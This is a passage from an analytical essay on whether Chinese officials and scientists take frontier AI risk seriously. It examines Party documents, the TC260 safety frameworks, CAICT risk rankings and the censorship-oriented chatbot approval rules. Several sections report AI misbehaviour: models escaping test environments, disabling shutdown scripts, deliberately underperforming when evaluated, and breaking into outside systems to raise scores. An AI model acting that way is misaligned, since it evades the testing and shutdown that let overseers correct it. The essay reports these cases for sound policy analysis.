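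Outsiders can't infer what an adviser said from a seat on a committee. *AI Safety in China #20* notes that the Politburo's 2025 session on AI was its first since 2018, so Gao must have led his session no later than 2018, at least three years before the paper on AGI. His session is good evidence that he had access to the Politburo, but no evidence that he warned it about catastrophe. A slide that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence prepared for Premier Li Qiang's visit to AI laboratories in early 2024 is more informative. It contained the only reference to safety that Concordia found in the public materials, so the scientists did present the subject to the premier, but briefly.

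Sheehan's evidence for the last step is mostly that official statements became clearer and stronger after scientists issued warnings. The most famous warnings don't fit this sequence well. Yao's paper, the first IDAIS meeting and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative all date from October 2023, so the paper and the meeting can hardly have caused the initiative. Li spoke at Davos in January 2024 about red lines to avoid existential risks, two months before the IDAIS scientists agreed on theirs. Earlier, less publicized advice may have mattered more, and Xue's committee had called for human control of AI two years before Xi did. But ChatGPT and the approach of the British summit could also explain much of the change.

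Colville's objection that sincere scientists are not enough to move the government applies to this step. Several episodes support him. For example, Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24* summarised a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The state therefore has expert advisers who tell it that the risk is not urgent. Sheehan's chain omits these advisers because it starts with the scientists who are worried.

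The slow progress of a national AI law also fits Colville's view. By spring 2024, two groups of Chinese experts had published drafts with provisions such as value alignment for AGI and special oversight of large models. Staff from the legislature and the CAC attended a meeting about one of the drafts. A year later, *AI Safety in China #21* reported that official plans suggested no rush to pass a law, and that the first national standards on AI security still dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

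Officials' lists of dangers can also differ sharply from the scientists'. The minister of state security's September 2026 essay put threats to social stability first and cyber threats second, and did not mention human extinction (Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*).

Some of the scientists' concerns have still reached official texts. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing warned in its 2026 AI safety framework that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, which is close to the danger that Gao and his co-authors described in 2021. Scientists can also act without waiting for the leadership, as they did when they founded CnAISDA (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). The third step therefore holds for the wording of some documents, though outsiders can't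 separate the scientists' influence from the effect of officials watching AI improve. The scientists' statements give little reason to think that their worry determines which goal takes priority when safety conflicts with growth or competition.

### How much depends on Concordia AI

If Concordia were unreliable, the optimists would lose the counts of papers and dialogues but keep most of their argument. Gao's paper and Yao's statements are public, and Sheehan's project uses Chinese-language sources. The media study and the essay on Huang, Zhou and Zhang both draw on public Chinese texts. Concordia also published the dataset behind its 2024 count, so a sceptic who reads Chinese could recount without the papers on watermarks.

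The small circle of Western analysts is a broader problem, because its members may share blind spots that have nothing to do with Concordia. Oliver Guest supervised the media study, and Karson Elmgren commented on it. Both wrote about CnAISDA with Scott Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Concordia, which is based in Beijing, presumably has to respect the same political limits as the scientists, but it still publishes facts that help sceptics. In 2024, for example, it wrote that top leaders were promoting faster development and stronger safety or security "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". Its omissions are harder to judge. It excludes military AI from its survey, saying it wants to focus on non-military risks, but a Beijing organisation would also have little freedom to write about military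 AI.

Concordia tends to interpret its evidence more generously than the facts require. It cited China's signature at Bletchley, its joint statement with France and its planned talks with Washington as signs of "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". Sheehan thought the Bletchley signature left open the question of China's motives. Concordia also took leading researchers' awards and citation rankings as a sign that their future safety work would be good, though it admitted that these measures were incomplete. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies on reading the research, and finds that the training of SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou's laboratory presents as safe by design, does not obviously differ from that of a standard frontier model.

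These judgements may owe as much to Concordia's purpose as to its location. Concordia wants China and the West to cooperate on AI safety, and its 2024 report includes proposals for how they could. A group in Washington with the same aim might well have made similar judgements. In a typical passage, Concordia reported that Chinese regulators had relaxed a restrictive draft of the country's 2023 rules on generative AI after feedback from industry, and read this as a signal of support for more capable AI. It added that the final rules still imposed costs on companies that most other countries did not.

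## Party and government documents

A phrase in a Party document can mean much more or much less than it seems to. Outsiders cannot attend the meetings where leaders approve these texts, but they can check who issued a document, where a phrase appears in it, which subjects the drafters put beside it, and how official commentaries later explained it.

A document's issuer affects both its legal force and its political authority. Ng sorts Chinese AI policy by how binding it is, from regulations down to voluntary measures. Political authority is a separate scale. A decision by the Party's top leaders has great authority but gives companies no specific instructions, whereas a rule on labelling AI-made images binds companies even though Xi may never have seen it.

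Analysts also compare new phrases with older ones. For years senior leaders repeated that China must "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan concluded from the context that they were thinking of national security and sovereign control over AI, rather than the technical safety of the systems. A new speech that repeats this phrase therefore adds almost no evidence that the leadership fears frontier AI risk.

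### The Third Plenum clause

In July 2024 the Party's top leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting held once every five years to set economic and social policy. Their decision contains one clause on AI safety, which the official English translation gives as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds firmer because regulation implies rules that companies must obey. Both versions translate *anquan* as "safety", but that choice of word doesn't establish what the leaders meant.

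Sheehan therefore looked at where the clause appears. It is in a large section on national security risks, in a subsection on "public security governance" that deals with emergency response and disaster relief. The subsection covers, in order, food and drug safety, the monitoring and control of biological risks, cybersecurity, and AI. Sheehan inferred that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He was confident that they did not mean chatbot content, because the decision deals with that briefly in a separate section.

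The negative half of this inference is stronger. The drafters had already addressed AI-generated content separately, so they had little reason to mention it again alongside hazards such as floods and contaminated food. A regulator could still include political content when implementing the clause, as the CAC did when it required *anquan* evaluations in its earlier rules.

The positive half of the argument is weaker because the closest provision to the one on AI is about cybersecurity. If nearby provisions indicate what the AI provision means, the leaders may have been thinking mainly of hackers who steal AI models or use them in attacks. Sheehan mentions the cybersecurity provision but calls it vague. The two readings overlap, since an AI-driven attack on a power grid would be both a cyber problem and a public disaster. But someone could worry about such attacks without believing that AI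 might escape human control.

Soon after the plenum, an interviewee told China Media Project that its reference to AI safety was the first direct one in such a high-level document, and took it to mean public safety rather than content safety. The interviewee added that the leadership now saw AI governance as an issue of national power, no longer mainly as a matter of managing public opinion. That would explain why the plenum addressed AI safety, but concern for national power is a different motive from fear of an accident.

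An official explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the extreme risks that worry Western safety researchers. A later opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, came closer to their concerns, stressing the dangers of large models and calling for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan concluded that the leaders saw AI safety as a matter of large-scale public threats and planned to act, but that it was unclear which threats they meant.

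The explainer probably deserves more weight than the opinion article, because it came out with the decision, while an opinion article may promote its author's personal cause. Yet the explainer does not fit the clause well. Its list includes unemployment, which has no obvious place in a subsection on disaster relief, so the list looks more like a general inventory of worries about AI than an explanation of this clause. Sheehan's reading is the most plausible of those available, but the commentaries do not confirm it.

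Later events are a better check, because a system of supervision needs institutions and rules. The first detailed official account of AI risks appeared only two months after the plenum. CnAISDA, which Singer and colleagues regard as pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI, launched seven months after the plenum.

### Loss of control in the regulator's framework

In September 2024 a Chinese standards body working under the CAC's guidance issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called it the country's first and noted its "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares the framework's two versions. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop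 self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In September 2025 they added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first, and included a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

This wording is much less ambiguous than the plenum's because it describes a machine that copies itself and competes with people for power, not a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer or a product from an untrustworthy foreign supplier. An expert interpretation on the CAC's website supports this reading. According to Reuters, it said the new principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and it referred to "AI breaking loose".

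*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the 2025 version about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The concern about open-source models is more surprising because Chinese developers promote open models, partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and adapt them. Drafters who only wanted to make national strategy look good would have had reason to leave this concern out.

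Sheehan and Singer present the framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, which is a narrower claim than saying that China's leaders hold that view. Some of these experts belong to the group of scientists whose statements analysts already cite, so the framework does not independently confirm what the experts think. It does show that the regulator accepted their concern.

A further revision appeared in September 2026. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes Beijing as quietly releasing it while rejecting a plan from Anthropic's chief executive to slow frontier development worldwide. Lee, of SCSP, notes that the latest version recognises both loss of control and biological risks from AI. The concern has lasted through three versions, so the drafters probably did not add it for a single diplomatic occasion, although officials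 usually risk little by leaving existing text in place.

The framework's main weakness as evidence of sincerity is that its guidance does not bind developers, while China's binding AI rules deal largely with content. According to Reuters, more specific rules are beginning to appear in guidelines on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), which the CAC issued jointly in May 2026. The guidelines require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

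The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. Sheehan's method suggests a narrow meaning, because the other risks listed are ordinary security faults. The phrase probably covers an agent that deletes the wrong files or spends a customer's money, rather than one that competes with humanity for power. The term's meaning seems to have narrowed as it moved closer to enforcement. Guarding against such faults may still help with the larger danger, since an operator who can interrupt a faulty agent is better prepared to interrupt a hostile one.

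### Texts that put the risks in order

A ranking of risks is more informative than a list, because an official can easily add a risk to a list, but a ranking must place some risks below others. In a November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority. CAICT has more official standing than the term "think tank" suggests. In his newsletter ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points out that the report's four authors have affiliations that include that ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

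CAICT ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. *AI Safety in China #24* gives its main examples:

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
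| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

This method is biased against unprecedented dangers. Likelihood and maturity overlap, because an immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon, so CAICT in effect marked loss of control down twice for being distant. To take invented numbers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of control that killed 10 million people would mean an expected toll of 10,000 deaths. Most people would consider that worse than a leak of customer data that was sure to happen. Either CAICT thought the chance was far smaller, or it was not weighing severity in this way. It did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

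The low ranking makes the report more credible as evidence of belief. Authors trying to impress foreign safety researchers would hardly have ranked those researchers' greatest fear below chatbot data leaks, so the description of its severity as very high is probably sincere. The report is therefore decent evidence that well-placed officials and advisers consider the danger real but remote.

CAICT's own testing fits its ranking. Ding noticed that its April 2024 safety benchmark covered an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT did put serious work into cyber misuse, testing 15 open-source coding models from three Chinese developers and rating nine as medium risk and two as high. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7%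 of attempts.

Omissions are harder to interpret than rankings. Concordia was surprised that CAICT's report contained nothing on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. Three days later, the central government published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" but made no similar point about biological or nuclear weapons. Concordia suggested that the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted. If so, analysts would be mistaken to infer the government's priorities from which of these risks the white paper mentioned.

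The essay that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in a CAC journal on 13 September 2026 raises a similar problem. In Cowhig's translation, Chen begins with Xi's instructions on AI and calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He then lists six risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes the first, that AI is "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen had in mind hostile forces that mass-produce political rumours. According to Lee, he warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest.

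Thorbecke reads the essay as a sign that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart before any rogue system can kill them. Lee calls it the clearest evidence of what China's debate is about. Both readings give too little weight to who wrote it. Chen runs the civilian intelligence service, which also handles political security at home, so he would very likely have put political security first whether or not other leaders feared losing control of AI. An essay that put runaway AI first would have been far more informative.

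The essay is better evidence about Chen's own ministry, which has enough power to shape any safety policy. The ministry's use of *anquan* clearly includes the security of the regime. Chen also seems sincerely alarmed by frontier AI, but only by American systems. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive risk control system soon. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology. Real fear of a rival's AI can therefore be a reason to build AI faster.

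### One sentence in *Qiushi*

The most explicit text appeared two months later in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) discussed cross-border security risks, including deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wrote that, more alarming still, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might even threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion".

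Chen's essay put threats to political security first, and analysts took this as a sign of their importance. Qing Yuan's list puts the threat to human survival last, but the phrase "more alarming still" indicates that the list ends with the worst threat, so an analyst who assumed that the first item is always the most important would misread it.

jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take the key term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean rapid progress in general rather than an AI that keeps improving itself. But elsewhere in the essay, Qing Yuan describes advanced agents as already showing signs of continuous self-evolution, which favours the self-improvement reading. The warning about human survival is clear on either translation.

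Sheehan's view is that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language. The objections are that the text may be only the journal's opinion and that it doesn't call for slowing down. These positions are compatible because Sheehan compares the text with earlier ones, while the objections concern what the government will do.

The comparison holds up, though the change was smaller than it sounds. In November 2025, a report by experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, said that AI posed risks and that "even human survival" was at stake. Yi Zeng led the report with a Cambridge researcher. The official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a dialogue with Zeng on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng (彭 和 曾), 2026). The idea had been circulating in official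 venues for a year, usually with an expert's name attached, before the Party's theory journal stated it in November 2026 without attributing it to a scientist.

Eleven days later, Qiushi's website republished the part of the essay on challenges as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026) and kept the warning, so the editors evidently did not regard it as a slip. This establishes that the Party's theorists may discuss human extinction in these terms, but it does not show that the Party has decided to act on the idea. The plenum decision had much more authority but was much vaguer. Analysts have yet to identify a text that combines the plenum's authority with *Qiushi*'s clarity. Xi's July 2026 speech, in which he said AI should "always remain under human control", comes closest, but Arcesati's doubts about what he meant by loss of control apply to it.

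As some commentators stress, Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown. Qing Yuan wanted firm red lines and continued human control over AI, but also room for industry to experiment and freedom for each country to choose its own rules. The essay recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Governments would therefore not begin with the danger that Qing Yuan found most alarming. A diplomat could defend this order, since rivals may need to practice cooperating on easier subjects first, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that the danger is close.

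In July, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) had been franker about the trade-off in a commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame if AI Goes Out of Control?"). Zhong Yan discussed how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explained the thought experiment of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of a complete loss of control. The commentary also included the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun, but leaned towards treating the risk as real. Zhong Yan then insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer, and blamed the United States for leaving development to the market and paying too little attention to safety.

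This suggests that the new frankness arose because loss of control became a convenient subject once the runaway model was American. That can't be the whole explanation, since the framework described loss of control in 2024. But it weakens the evidence from these two texts, because a government with no fear of AI would also welcome the chance to point out an American failure. A Chinese example would have been more persuasive, and one was available by November. Reuters reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Qing Yuan wrote only of "frontier models" without naming any.

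### Control and speed

Lee's essay for SCSP, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, came out seven weeks before the *Qiushi* article and is the most developed argument that Western analysts misread such texts. Lee holds that Americans argue about safety and speed, or how fast models should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure them. Lee argues that the main tension in China is between control and speed, because the Party's immediate worry is that AI's spread will weaken its command over information, data and social order, while its industrial policy promotes rapid adoption.

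Lee associates control with the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China, and speed with the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A smaller community concerned with frontier risk includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and parts of academia, but Lee thinks it has far less institutional authority than either camp. Lee admits that this division is imperfect and that the boundaries between the camps are unclear.

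*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) also argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. Kuo, in The Straits Times, imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. A state that can do this may well fear runaway AI less than a liberal democracy does. But the response works only if officials notice in time and know what to shut down. They might not if an AI copied itself and acquired outside resources, as in the framework's scenario, so the framework's drafters evidently aren't confident that such a response would work.

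The framework is also the document that fits Lee's map least well. Lee places the CAC on the control side, yet the CAC supervises the body that wrote the regulator's most explicit passages about loss of control. Officials whose job is to control information may find it easier to take the idea of an uncontrollable machine seriously than officials who want factories to adopt AI. CAICT's ranking is consistent with this guess, because its parent ministry is on the speed side. The plenum clause also fits the map poorly, because the leaders separated AI safety from content in their most authoritative text on the subject.

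Lee's argument is stronger on which goals have power behind them, and specific wording helps identify those goals. The government's "AI+" plan aims for the adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, so superiors can tell if officials miss the targets. The plenum's clause on AI safety has no comparable number or date. This suggests that officials are expected to put more effort into adoption than safety, although safety is harder to express as a percentage.

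The wording of party and government documents can provide some evidence of officials' beliefs and priorities, but it is poor evidence of what the state would do if a leading Chinese model failed a test for loss of control. That depends on who has the power to stop a release and whether they would use it. In a late 2025 essay summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. A law with such a clause would be stronger evidence than another warning about human survival, because it would specify when a named body may act and let outsiders see whether it did.

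## Censorship rules as evidence

Chinese regulators can already keep a chatbot off the market until its answers satisfy them. They use this power mainly to control what AI systems say, including about politics. Some Western analysts conclude that China means censorship when it talks about AI safety. Others think the state has learned to restrain its AI companies and could use the same powers to address frontier AI risk.

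### How a chatbot gets approved

The binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot or image generator. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC.

On paper the filing looks like a formality. The Interim Measures borrowed it from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company register up to ten working days after launch. The practice is much stricter, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through these steps:

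1. The company registers its algorithm, which is fairly easy.
2. If the product is for the public, the company makes a second filing for large models. It submits a self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It gives provincial regulators test accounts, so that they can question the model before launch.
4. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
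5. After launch, regulators stay in touch with the company about what the model may say.

The lawyers disagreed about some details, such as whether the company or the CAC starts the second filing. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. It does not publish rejections, and one lawyer said a company can't really fail because it can always try again.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, so registration worked more like a licence. The lawyers' account supports Sheehan on public chatbots. Zhang's description fits the first registration better than the second.

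### What the standard tests

Companies prepare their filings with the help of a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. It is a recommended standard, not a law, but Bit Wise thought in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that an earlier draft might become binding in practice.

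The process starts with the training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the developer checks a random sample and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer checks again after collection, then filters all the data with keywords, automatic classifiers or human spot checks.

Next the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions about 31 listed risks and updates them at least once a month. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of the listed risks. They also use a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those they ask. Another bank of at least 500 contains questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. The model may refuse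 no more than 5% of these, so it can't pass by refusing every question about politics.

| Category of risk | Number of risks | Example | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity or gender | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property | 20 | None set |
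| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy | 20 | None set |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | 20 | None set |

The first category gets the most keywords, and the questions a model must refuse come only from the first two. Politics is clearly the priority, but even "core socialist values" includes bans on pornography and the promotion of violence, which many Western companies also restrict.

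Developers run these tests themselves, and Bit Wise warns that they may be able to fake some of the paperwork, for example by hiding non-compliant training data. The regulators' own tests are harder to cheat. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, found that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the draft standard did. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

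### Colville's argument

In the July 2025 essay for the China Media Project, Colville used the standard to interpret the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December. Scott Singer had read the pledge as a sign that Chinese developers agreed with foreign ones on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville's argument against this reading has four steps:

1. The pledge and the standard both use the word *anquan*.
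2. The standard puts the political security of the regime first.
3. Ten of the 17 companies had input into the standard, and it had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew what was in it.
4. "Safety" in the pledge therefore probably means a Party-led effort that puts political security first.

The first step is true but proves little, because *anquan* is a broad word. The standard's official English title uses "security", while CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they thought the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems.

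The second step is well supported. Colville also examined a set of sample questions that a key body in the drafting process helped write, and that sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and suggest that academic research or public art could be a form of terrorism or extremism. Colville attributes the standard to the CAC and dates it to March 2025, but the document lists different issuers and a different date. This discrepancy hardly matters, since the CAC runs the filings that the standard supports.

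The list of drafters broadly confirms the third step. It includes DeepSeek and units of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Qihoo 360, all of which signed the pledge. But the largest AI companies would probably help write a standard they had to follow, and would join an industry pledge, whatever the pledge meant. The overlap is about as likely on Singer's reading as on Colville's, so it does little to help decide between them.

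The standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), is a clear counterexample to the fourth step. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, also wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework. Besides the 31 risks, the forerunner contains the February 2024 warning about deception, self-copying and self-modification, and an instruction to developers to watch for the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. *Anquan* in this document therefore covered both political content and frontier risk. The drafters included Zhipu AI, which signed the pledge, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a large group of safety researchers, so helping to write censorship rules evidently doesn't prevent an organisation from worrying about other dangers.

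However, the sentence about frontier risk had disappeared by the May 2024 draft and is also missing from the final standard. A regulator could treat a recipe for nerve gas as a danger to national security or to people's health, but the 2025 standard does not require developers to test for one. One innocent explanation is that the sentence came with no tests and so did not belong in a document about testing. TC260 also gave the subject much more space in its September 2024 framework. But the framework is only guidance, while regulators use the standard to help decide which chatbots to approve. Colville is right about the standard's priorities, but the standard is weaker evidence about the pledge, because by December 2024 the signatories could have learned both meanings of *anquan* from the same committee.

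Colville also links the pledge's promise of "red-teaming" to the standard's question bank. Red-teaming usually means trying to trick a model into misbehaving. Bit Wise points out that the draft standard required only plain questions and answers, with no attempts to get around a model's defences. If the companies meant the term in its usual sense, they promised something the draft did not require.

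### Three chatbots and a question about Uyghurs

As a check, Colville and colleagues asked three models in English whether they could recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The question sounds harmless, but the sample questions class efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity".

Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 named no programmes and gave stock statements about the government's work to preserve the traditional culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B recommended some, but it also praised government initiatives and appreciation of Uyghur culture within the bounds of national unity. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed.

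This is a very small test, with one question reported for all three models, a second for only one of them, no repeated trials and no foreign models for comparison. That is enough to illustrate political control, which nobody in this debate denies and which the larger *Guided Intelligence* study also found. But the questions could not have revealed anything about frontier risk, because the testers did not ask for help with a virus. A company that trains its model to recite the official line on Xinjiang may or may not also train it to refuse such requests.

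### The regulatory-capacity reply

Sheehan had described the opposite inference two years before Colville's essay, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He wrote that tools such as the algorithm registry can act as "regulatory scaffolding" for later rules. Governments can use disclosure requirements, model audits and technical standards for censorship or for democratic oversight. Like Colville, Sheehan saw information control as the overriding goal of China's first AI rules, but he also asked what else regulators could do with the tools they had built.

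Ng gave an example in 2024. If regulators became worried that AI could help somebody develop a biological weapon, they could require companies to test for this in the self-assessments they already submit. They would not need a new agency or law.

China has already used these tools against a physical danger, through an agency whose main job is censorship, and companies responded. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine caused a public outcry by describing how delivery companies' algorithms set such tight deadlines that drivers ran red lights, and some died. Sheehan writes in the Carnegie Endowment paper that advisers on the rules for recommendation algorithms told him the outcry was why the rules included protections for workers. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one delivery platform told him that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan did not establish whether drivers'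 conditions materially improved, and police often detained the leaders of drivers' strikes.

The case also shows a limit of regulation that responds to public anger. The CAC is unusually sensitive to that anger because it monitors what people say online. Here, delivery drivers had died and millions of people used the apps. A model that might one day escape human control has no victims yet to prompt an outcry, and an agency that waited for one would act too late.

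The existing tests are also poorly suited to frontier risk. A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. This may be tolerable for political gaffes, but a model that explained how to make nerve gas one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because a capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. The rules also don't cover models that a company never offers to the public. A developer could use such a model internally to write code, and it could copy itself or resist shutdown as easily as a public chatbot could.

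Regulators would also need different skills. At an early meeting with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, CAC officials understood so little of the technology that the company's representatives had to explain it with metaphors. Sheehan doubted in 2023 that the CAC could keep its leading role once regulation moved beyond online content. Officials have learned since then. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that several agencies quickly warned about data leaks, malicious plugins and known vulnerabilities when the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026. These are ordinary security problems rather than censorship, and TC260 drafted a guide to using OpenClaw securely.

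The record on willingness is mixed. The CAC relaxed its 2023 draft rules partly because other parts of the bureaucracy objected that China could not sacrifice its whole AI industry to censor language models, as Sheehan told Colville in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024). In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline filing and cut companies' costs. If economic officials can win concessions on political censorship, which the Party cares about more than almost anything, they could probably also win them on a danger that many officials consider remote.

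But regulators were still enforcing the rules. Entrepreneurs at the 2024 Shanghai conference described a CAC that was constantly testing models and changing its mind, by the day or week, about what content was unacceptable. Sheehan had expected it to be more hands-off and revised his view. This is good evidence that the Chinese state can impose heavy burdens on AI companies over a risk it cares about, at least for public chatbots, but it does not show that the state cares enough about frontier risk to do the same.

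### Whether frontier risks have entered the rules

If China were adapting its censorship system to address frontier AI risk, the change should appear in the requirements that companies must meet. So far it has appeared mostly in guidance and voluntary tests.

| Date | Document | Status | Treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | TC260's forerunner to the standard | Guidance for filings | Calls for caution about deception, self-copying, malware and weapons, without tests |
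| May 2024 | Draft national standard | Draft | Drops that passage |
| April 2025 | Final national standard | Recommended, supports filings | No specific mention |
| February 2026 | CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | State-backed think tank's tests | Adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields |
| April 2026 | TC260's priorities for the year | Work plan | Lists agents and guardrails, but not weapons or loss of control |
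| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Describes models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or launch cyberattacks |

CAICT's new benchmark, which reverses its narrower focus in 2025, is the closest to an actual test. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and Concordia could not say when the rest would follow. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* on another state-led benchmark, which addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

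TC260's priorities are a better guide to what companies will soon have to do. The committee listed agents, guardrails, grading AI applications by risk, assessing companies' security capabilities, chatbots that imitate people, and protecting data and personal information. Work on agents could include loss of control, since an agent can do more damage than a chatbot. Tests of whether a model helps with weapons might fit under guardrails, but they have no other obvious place on the list.

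The committee plainly knows about the dangers its priorities leave out. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a section on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The committee concluded that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. It also called for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk. Officials released the framework at the opening ceremony of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

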